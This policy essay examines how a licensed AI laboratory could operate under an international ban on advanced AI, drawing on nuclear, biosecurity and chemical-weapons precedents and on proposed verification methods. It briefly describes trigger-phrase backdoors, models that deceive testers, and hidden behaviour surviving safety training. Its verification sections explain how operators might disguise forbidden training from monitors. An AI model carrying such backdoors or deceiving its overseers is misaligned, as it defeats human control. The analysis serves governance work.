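Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, without ever working for it. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, and went back many times with his employers' consent, although he had no clearance for it. In late 1974, a few months after writing to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services, he was assigned to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, and had them to himself for 16 days.

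Khan left suddenly in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan could buy components from firms that already knew how to make them. The anti-nuclear group WISE reports that a Dutch parliamentary commission found lax security at Urenco and FDO in 1980, and concluded that Khan could still obtain sensitive technology through his contacts after he left.

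Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work because he kept asking about matters outside his own projects. His employer moved him away from enrichment in October 1975, two months before he fled. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could follow his activities. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

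By then he was becoming an exporter. His network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and probably North Korea, and he reportedly made more than $100 million from Libya alone. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that the equipment inspectors saw in Libya was clearly based on Urenco designs (*Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*).

Libya's programme was still in its early stages, although deliveries had begun in 1997. It had received complete centrifuges and weapon blueprints, and had thousands of parts on order. Pakistan had done far more in less time with stolen drawings and a man who had spent three years around the machines, which suggests that an experienced person is more useful than a set of documents. A licensed AI laboratory should therefore worry about its subcontractors' engineers as well as its own scientists.

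### The bird flu papers

Scientists can also spread a dangerous method by publishing it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people.

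The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises it on research others could misuse, to review the two papers. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details that would help someone misuse the work.

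The journals *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, provided the government found a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded this was impractical. The following month the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

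The board had decided that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gave another reason for not publishing only part of it. There was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to take the job. Partial publication was therefore never properly tested in this case.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript to an American journal. He first said he would never apply, and could have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied and received the licence in April 2012. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier's employer already had its licence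 and so had no case to bring. This left unsettled whether a government can require a licence for a scientific paper.

Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking laboratory rules. The rules governed the virus, and hardly anyone had thought about the information. By the time officials did, Fouchier had announced the main result at a conference in Malta. His success had also surprised him, so a review before the experiment might not have identified the danger.

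American officials responded by reviewing the work earlier, when a government agency decides whether to fund it. One condition in the 2013 rules for H5N1 research was that researchers expect to share their findings broadly, since secret flu research would do little for public health. A licensed AI laboratory would have trouble meeting that condition, because many of its most useful findings would also be among the most dangerous to share.

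### Jobs for former weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were paid badly or not at all. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded with the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid these scientists to do civilian research. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking the employment of AI researchers under a ban, and for offering incentives alongside penalties.

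The best evidence that the approach helped is a survey of about 600 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The difference might partly reflect who applied for grants, and what people tell an interviewer may not match what they would do. Still, no large exodus of Soviet weapons scientists came to light. The programme also depended on Russia's goodwill as host. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

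A ban on advanced AI would also put specialists out of work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could afford to pay each of them $500,000 a year to do permitted research, which would cost $2.5 billion a year. But some AI researchers already have enough money never to work again, whereas a Soviet physicist in 1994 might have been grateful for a few hundred dollars a month. Interesting work may matter more to these researchers, and a licensed facility could offer some, but that work would also teach them more of the know-how the ban is meant to contain.

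### Secret from birth

Scher and colleagues take most of their legal models for restricting AI research from American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons secret by default, until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified as soon as somebody thinks of it, even somebody at a private company who has never seen a government document.

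Under the equivalent rule for AI, if a student stumbled on a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models, the method would be secret from the moment of discovery. Scher and colleagues propose that every country set up a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries. The reports would go to the technical body's research division, where every member government would have a representative, and the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. The two governments best able to use the student's method would therefore learn it. That is probably better than giving it to only one of them, because neither would gain a lead, but each would have to trust the other not to use it.

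In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, tested the born-secret rule by planning to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the 1954 version of the act, the government obtained one of the few injunctions in American history against publishing a story, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The injunction blocked the article for six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government then dropped the case because the information had appeared elsewhere, according to EBSCO. The magazine ran the article in its November issue exactly as Morland had written it. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech.

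Other tools extend further into ordinary research. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American officials forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography patents. Export rules also treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people work in the same American building. Many ordinary conversations in an international laboratory would therefore require a licence.

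People can evade export controls, as they did with encryption software. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and used arms export rules to restrain its spread until 1996. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program, later printed its source code in books, which the export rules exempted, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

The record suggests that secrecy laws delay publication and deter people with jobs to lose, but cannot recover information once it is out. Deterrence may still be very useful. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on publishing and funding dangerous research would slow it considerably.

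### Why AI methods are harder to hold

Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, had to copy and describe complicated engineering, and the Soviets needed factories to use it. An AI training method may fit on a few pages, and a researcher who has worked with it for a year can reproduce it from memory.

Using a leaked training method still takes chips, just as using a stolen bomb design in 1949 still took plutonium. Chips are also harder to buy secretly than Khan's centrifuge parts were. Khan had a list of nearly 100 suppliers, whereas TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced processor chips. But a better training method reduces the number of chips needed, which a stolen bomb design did not do for plutonium. If a leaked method were as big an improvement as the transformer, sixteen unmonitored H100s could do in a little over three months what now takes them two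 years. Everyone who learned the method would gain the same speedup, and no treaty could reverse that.

MAGIC's staff would have to sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as the ultimate penalty, and non-compete clauses that would keep them out of similar projects afterwards. The non-compete clauses would do less than they appear to, because a general ban would already make similar projects illegal. They would mainly affect former staff who went on to permitted work with small models, where those staff could use the laboratory's methods without obviously breaking a rule.

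Safety findings are the hardest secrets to classify. Take Hausenloy and colleagues' technique for matching a large opaque model with a smaller one, and suppose it lets a model with 10 billion weights do the work of one with 100 billion. An honest user would replace the large model with the small one, but a less careful user would apply the technique to the 100 billion weights they already had, and might get something comparable to a model with a trillion. Both would follow the same instructions, so a reviewer could not publish them for the first use and withhold them for the second.

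Some safety research would help someone violating the ban less than other research. A test that detects lying gives a developer little direct help in making a model more capable, though it could help someone train a model to pass the test. Publishing evidence that a safety method fails is usually less dangerous than publishing a method that works. Reviewers would need to judge each result by what someone violating the ban could do with it, whatever the laboratory's reason for producing it.

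### How fast methods spread now

Scher and colleagues compared the scores of existing models and estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

Another indication of how quickly know-how spreads is the lag between closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

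Neither figure separates leaks from the other ways a developer can catch up, such as reading papers, hiring a rival's staff, discovering the same thing independently or training on a rival model's answers. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of models whose developers prepared for them. The figures do show that keeping the weights secret has given closed developers a lead of months rather than decades.

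OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a description of its method. DeepSeek may have needed to know little more than that the approach worked, though OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers.

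A licensed laboratory could keep a method secret more easily than OpenAI can. It would have no public product whose answers a rival could copy, and under a ban far fewer rivals would have the computers to try an idea. Methods would therefore probably spread more slowly under a working ban than they do now. If the ban were failing and several countries had hidden projects, methods would spread at closer to the current speed.

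### Who checks a secret result?

Secrecy also makes research worse, because outsiders find mistakes that a laboratory's own staff miss. A government that has spent billions on a facility would have an interest in believing good news from it.

One option is to publish the findings without the methods. The laboratory might report that it had trained a model to deceive its users, that standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour and that a new technique had succeeded, without describing that technique. Other scientists could debate the evidence but not repeat the experiment. The H5N1 dispute suggests that this works only if a system for giving the full details to qualified people exists before the first paper that needs it. The licence should specify which body holds the full papers, who may read them and the deadline for deciding on each request.

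Another option is staged release. A result could go first to a few cleared reviewers, then to government testing institutes, and to everyone else after a fixed period unless reviewers objected. OpenAI tried this kind of release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Before it had finished, two young computer scientists built their own copy of the largest version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A delay would work better under a ban, because repeating a large training run without permission would be a crime, but it would work less well for a method that anyone could try on a small model.

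Reviewers could also work inside the facility, with full access and a right to publish their conclusions but not the technical details. They would need protection from the secrecy rules, because MAGIC's threat of prison for disclosure might stop a scientist from reporting that the laboratory had ignored a dangerous result. Scher and colleagues would make non-disclosure agreements void for people who report violations in good faith, and would have member states offer them asylum. That would more clearly protect a scientist who reported a forbidden experiment than one who thought a permitted experiment had been misinterpreted, so the licence should cover scientific disagreements too.

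None of these arrangements would be enough to justify ending the ban. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely. A dozen cleared reviewers could not provide that, and most other scientists would want to examine the method before they agreed. The laboratory would then have to publish much of what is needed to build the banned system while the ban was still in force.

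## Who would be let in, and who would decide?

Whoever may read a sealed laboratory's results will have a large influence on when the ban can end. Proposals often treat three decisions about access as one: which institutions get a licence, which people may work in the building, and who may see what they find. A government could help license a laboratory without having any of its citizens inside. A scientist who works there might see less of the results than an outside reviewer who visits twice a year.

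### Choosing the staff

Under MAGIC, the single-laboratory proposal, only one institution would have a licence, so admission is mostly a matter of which researchers to let in. Hausenloy and colleagues propose selecting them based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. They also propose monitoring the scientists' lifestyles, which in intelligence work usually means watching their money, travel and contacts.

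These criteria conflict. Most people with the expertise work for a few AI companies or own shares in them, so a strict rule on conflicts of interest would exclude many of the best candidates. Security checks make international representation harder, because a government can vet its own citizens thoroughly but its rivals will not trust the result. If each candidate needed the consent of five governments, and each government independently rejected one in ten, only 59% would get through (0.9⁵). With ten governments, only 35% would. Some refusals would have nothing to do with security, so it might help to limit how many candidates each government can refuse a year.

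Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusion may conflict with security, so they would let every country join the moratorium but only a few researchers into the laboratory. They expect countries to join even without access to the research, for the economic benefits and greater safety. That is plausible for a country with no AI industry, but France, which would have to restrain its own AI companies, would probably also want some of its scientists in the laboratory.

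They also say that researchers need not move to one site, because they can work remotely. This would help with recruitment but is hard to reconcile with a laboratory cut off from the internet. Under the strictest security rules, a scientist from Brazil or India would have to move to the host country, perhaps with a family, and accept surveillance by its government.

MAGIC's non-disclosure and non-compete terms would be harsh on its staff, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no time limit for the non-compete. A scientist might leave after five years with no publications to show an employer and no right to describe their work. Because the ban would leave no other lawful employer for this work, somebody who thought an experiment was reckless could not move to a more careful competitor, and would have to either stay and argue or leave the field.

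Paying people after they leave would reduce this burden and make resignation a more realistic form of protest. If 30 scientists left each year and the laboratory paid each of them $500,000 a year for two years, it would support 60 former staff at a time, at $30 million a year. That is cheap for a project of this importance.

### Four ways to govern access

| Arrangement | Who decides | Middle powers | Universities | Independent critics |
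|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | Two governments, each with a veto | AI chips and a voice on research rules, but no council vote | Small experiments freely; larger ones with both governments' approval | Whistleblower protection, but no right to see results |
| Open treaty | All members, through an elected council | A vote and a turn on the council | Access through their governments | Whatever members disclose when they disagree |
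| CERN-style council | Member states with one vote each | An equal vote and places for their scientists | Much of the research | Published results, where security permits |
| National licences under common standards | Each government | Laboratories of their own | A licence from their own government | Whatever national law provides |

Scher and colleagues propose a council of the United States and China that could act only by consensus. Other governments could join its debates by invitation and would help decide which research to restrict, but they would see much less information than those two countries. In return for accepting the restrictions, countries could own and make AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and because no agreement would work without the United States and China. Those are good reasons to give both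 countries a veto over large training runs, but weaker reasons to let them control who reads the safety research.

Critics would learn very little under that draft. The head of the technical body could publish details of tests if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but a finding that someone had run a safety test carelessly would probably not qualify.

Miotti and Akash Wasil based parts of their draft treaty on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treat their members differently. The nuclear treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons. The chemical treaty applies the same ban to all members, who elect a 41-seat executive council from every region. Middle powers would surely prefer the chemical model. But a council like this overseeing a licensed laboratory would at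 times include governments eager to learn the laboratory's methods. Details might therefore be withheld from the council, and its members might have to vote on experiments they knew little about.

At CERN, each member state has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. Visiting university scientists do much of the research, so this model would give academics the most access. But the United States and China are unlikely to let smaller states outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security. Access to CERN can also depend on politics. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council let its cooperation agreements with Russia expire in 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. Brundage, who borrows CERN's name for his own proposal, would include companies as well as countries, and notes that the name doesn't specify how decisions would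 be made.

National licensing would suit universities that already have good relations with a regulator. It would also let a government license a company it favours and call that company's facility a safety laboratory. Common standards would limit this only if somebody outside the country could refuse or withdraw a licence, and outsiders would still need the host country's permission to enter the facility.

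### How outsiders get access today

Britain lost some of its access to American AI models in September 2026. Its AI Security Institute has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to a profile in The Indian Express. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. But it has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell it how they train their models.

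In late September the White House asked developers to stop giving the institute models before release. It argued that the United States should test the systems first because the companies are American, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the administration's reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal became public on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

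The interruption lasted only a couple of weeks, but it required no law, and Britain is a close ally. A government that hosted the world's only licensed laboratory could shut out foreign reviewers just as easily. The best protection may be a licence that requires experiments to stop whenever the host refuses entry to an agreed reviewer. The rule should cover only refusals by the host, because otherwise a rival could halt the work by withdrawing its own reviewers.

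Companies control access by choosing, and often paying, the people who examine them. On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would be its first embedded evaluator. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and question staff. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Accenture may work for other developers too, and Anthropic plans to add more evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

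Anthropic will itself pay its evaluator, Accenture, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The same day, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Unless that business is trivial, the arrangement breaks the letter's condition on other commercial business.

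Evaluators who take no money still depend on developers for access. According to Tom's Guide, METR examined Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They needed six, because a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

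As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies said they worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would stop a team embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI says it wants to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

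Insiders who talk to evaluators may also be at risk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. In a laboratory where disclosure could lead to prison, staff would need a written list of the reviewers they may speak to and what they may tell them.

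A ban would remove some of these conflicts. A laboratory with no competitors would have no trade secrets to protect, and governments could pay the reviewers. Managers could still cite secrecy to cut an embarrassing paragraph, so someone outside the laboratory should decide on redactions.

### Capture by the companies

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they supervise, which political scientists call capture. It can happen without bribery, when a regulator relies on the industry for information, staff and future jobs. Oversight of a licensed AI laboratory would be very vulnerable to capture, because the laboratory's scientists, reviewers and licensing officials would nearly all have trained at the same few companies.

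Former company staff might favour methods that suit their old employers, or push for an early end to the ban. Owning shares would make this worse, because much of the value of an AI company's stock would depend on when the ban ended. An employee with a large holding could make a lot of money by judging the evidence generously.

The British institute has tested the obvious remedy, divestment. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and The Indian Express said in a 2026 profile that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few people would make such a sacrifice. The institute also pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, though some of them turned down packages worth millions from AI companies.

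Better pay would help and is affordable. Anthropic and Accenture's combined $2 billion over five years would be enough to pay 400 people $1 million a year each. Governments could raise a similar sum and require every recruit to sell their shares, perhaps compensating them at a price fixed on the day the ban took effect. Neither measure would affect friendships, shared assumptions or the hope of a job when the ban ends. A rule against joining an AI company for several years afterwards would address the hope of a job, but would make recruitment harder.

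The evaluators' letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This is a useful safeguard if the organisations think differently, but five teams of former OpenAI engineers might all miss the same thing. The laboratory should therefore include some people who doubt that the ban is necessary and some who doubt that it should ever end, since scientists hired for their caution could also be captured by the laboratory itself, which depends on the ban for its existence.

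Governments can capture a laboratory too. Brundage suggests that the US National Security Agency might test the defences of his joint project, and acknowledges that government help with security could turn into control by the national security state. A team from several countries could share the testing, but each country's intelligence services would then learn where the weaknesses were.

### Power in the only lawful laboratory

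If the laboratory built a superintelligence that did what its operators wanted, they might be able to dominate everyone else, and the ban would have eliminated their competitors. Scher and colleagues reply to a similar worry about their agreement by comparing it with the present race, which they think would leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They argue that their agreement would allow time to build institutions first. This argument works for their draft, which has no standing laboratory and postpones superintelligence, but it is much weaker for a monopoly like MAGIC, which might eventually build very powerful systems under a single management.

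Rules about who holds office offer some protection. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall them. But the council decides by consensus, so either government could apparently block the recall of a director the other no longer trusted. A laboratory would be safer if any major member could suspend the director and bringing them back required agreement. If relations were bad, though, the post would often be vacant.

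Brundage would make it clear who may know the project's secrets and who may change an AI's behaviour. If the leaders lied about either, staff who knew the truth should be able to disprove the claim quickly, and the project would replace those leaders. Taking model weights out of the data centre would require a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

These ideas conflict with MAGIC's security rules. When scientists know only their own part of the work, few can tell whether the director is lying about the whole, and Brundage himself wants to divide up the algorithmic secrets. Misuse could also be hard to detect. Without stealing the weights, a few people could train a model to obey one person whenever it was given a particular phrase, and Anthropic's 2024 experiment showed that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training.

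A laboratory could make this harder by giving two teams from rival countries joint control of the training data, so that neither could add anything alone. This would probably stop a lone conspirator, but it would not stop an agreement between the two governments, which might prefer to share control of the only superintelligence between themselves rather than with the world.

The most dependable safeguard is a limit on what the laboratory may build, like the upper ceiling in Bilge's draft treaty. A director who can train only modest systems would gain little by seizing them. The ceiling would need to fall as methods improved, and the council would have to hold to it even when the laboratory's own scientists said that the next important experiment required a system just above it.

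## How could inspectors tell whether a facility was keeping to its licence?

A limit on what a laboratory may build protects outsiders only if they can check that the laboratory stays within it. At an ordinary data centre under a ban, any large training run is a violation, so inspectors only have to detect one. Scher and colleagues suggest making such runs impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables. Training needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model, so chips on slow links could still run a chatbot but could not train a new one.

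A licensed laboratory needs fast links between its machines because its work includes training AI models. Any forbidden work would run on the same machines as the allowed work, and from outside the building both would show up only as high electricity use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation and other institutions, divides the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared machines did anything else, and whether there are hidden machines. An operator who wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, which at a licensed laboratory is probably in undeclared work on declared machines.

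### One training run under the MIRI draft

Suppose a licensed laboratory wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP to see when it starts deceiving its testers. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the code, data and estimated computation, and the laboratory could use only methods on the approved list. Officials from the treaty's technical body could read the material on site while the laboratory logged what they opened, and they could refuse the run if the laboratory withheld too much.

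Researchers often adjust a run once it has started, so the technical body would also approve a set of small changes in advance. The researchers would report each change they made. Officials could inspect the model during training, pause the run and request the final model.

This is a sensible way to judge the run the laboratory describes, but it does not show that the laboratory ran the code it submitted, or that the chips did nothing else that week. The draft therefore also requires continuous on-site checks of how the chips are used. The options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running samples of the declared work. If none of these gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

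At sensitive sites, however, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. A laboratory licensed to do banned research would be among the most sensitive sites in the world, and automated checks are the least developed kind of check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. A licence should therefore require more access for human inspectors until the automated checks work.

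Under the draft, governments would register the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Otherwise, a laboratory that falsely wrote off 2% of 1,000 H100s could hide 20, more than the 16 the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

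### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Scher and colleagues would also have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In the version of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the treaty's agency does the interviews and supplies the auditors. That would suit a laboratory hosted by a third country, which might not want two foreign governments questioning its scientists.

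In the American–Chinese version, the researcher's home government may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. A scientist is unlikely to report a secret project while an official from that government is in the room. Baker and colleagues have a better arrangement, in which the laboratory regularly sends many employees to a building that the inspectors control. If all the visits last equally long, managers can't tell who used theirs to report something.

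These methods are ready to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. How well they would work here depends on how many people know about a violation. If 20 people knew and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%, compared with 23% if five people knew. MAGIC's policy of telling scientists only about their own part of the work would reduce the number of potential witnesses.

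### Checks on the computation itself

Inspectors could make some checks using features built into the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could then make the chip sign a record of the code and data it processed. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined encrypted data, so an inspector could test a model without receiving a copy of it. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this feature, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic.

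Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chip security features would withstand a determined government, because lone researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. Replacing the nearly four million data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Replacing 1,000 chips in one laboratory would cost about $30 million, plus the much larger cost of designing a secure version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility. Those that a treaty needs most, including hardware off-switches and chips that measure their own computation, are still at the research stage.

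Other checks would put separate devices next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would store a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. This suits a data centre that answers customers' questions all day. It would work less well against a secret training run, which could bring in its data under the name of a declared run and then send nothing out for weeks.

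Sensors on the power supply have produced the most encouraging results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers recorded the current flowing into Nvidia's H200 chips during training, inference and other work, and hid episodes of training within declared inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a similar test on simulated data-centre power, in which an opponent tried to avoid detection. The best disguise went undetected in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

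The permitted work in both tests was not training. A licensed laboratory could hide forbidden training behind permitted training, and the forbidden training would then need much less disguise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) takes a more general approach and calculates an upper limit on how much hidden computation could be taking place at a given power reading. It is still an open question how tight that limit can be when the operator is trying to cheat.

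The most promising check for a licensed laboratory is re-running samples of its work. A training run saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Inspectors could pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training steps between them on their own chips and compare the result with the later checkpoint. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only three include this check and seven include on-site inspectors. One of the eight, by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, instead combines inspectors, cameras, on-chip checks, approval before training and cryptographic proof that a run happened as declared.

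| Check | State of development | Problem at a licensed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, seals and cameras | Nuclear inspectors use similar tools now | They locate chips but do not reveal what the chips compute |
| Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers | In use in other fields | Few people may know about a violation |
| Slow links between chips | Available now | They would stop permitted training too |
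| Power and current sensors | Prototypes, tested on chips and in simulation | Permitted and forbidden training look alike |
| Re-running samples of training | Small experiments | It is harder when a model generates its own training data |
| Records signed by the chips | Basic features on sale; secure versions at the research stage | A capable operator may be able to forge them |
| Recording network traffic | Mostly designs on paper | Nobody has a proven way to match traffic to declared training |
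| Hardware off-switches | Research stage | Whoever controls the switch could misuse it |

### What nuclear inspectors can weigh

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, uses accounting to track plutonium and uranium. Operators record what arrives and leaves and periodically measure what they have, and inspectors compare the measurements with the records. Between visits, the agency relies on about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

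The agency sets its timetable by how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. It allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which a country would first have to enrich further.

This rule would require frequent inspections of AI facilities. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 could do it in 28 hours. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch either run in time, so inspectors would have to live on site. A laboratory with 100 chips would need almost four months for the same run. The licence could therefore limit the number of chips as well as the size of each run, to give inspectors time to notice a violation.

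The technical checks that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to catch violations involving thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Smaller violations could fall within the measurement error and go undetected.

Inspectors could count the hours that each chip was busy and ask the laboratory to account for them. This is the closest equivalent to weighing plutonium at a nuclear plant, where the accounting also has errors. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% at a plant that size would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. But missing plutonium still exists somewhere, and inspectors may find traces of it years later. Computation leaves no material to weigh, and somebody can copy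 the file it produces to another machine and delete the original.

### The chemical inspection that nobody requests

Inspectors regularly visit sites that governments declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, which the convention's executive council can block only by a three-quarters majority. No member requested one between 1997, when the convention took effect, and at least 2024. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and invites a demand in return, and making the request may expose an intelligence source. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

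Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on the chemical convention and would allow up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. However, their approval rule is much worse than the convention's, because each inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site.

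A challenge inspection would also find less at an AI laboratory than at a chemical plant. Under the convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect secrets. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples, because traces of nerve agents and their breakdown products can persist for years. At an AI laboratory, most of the evidence is on the computers, and 24 hours is enough time to delete it. Inspectors would have to rely on sealed recorders that the laboratory could not erase and that were running before anyone became suspicious.

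### Hiding a forbidden run among declared ones

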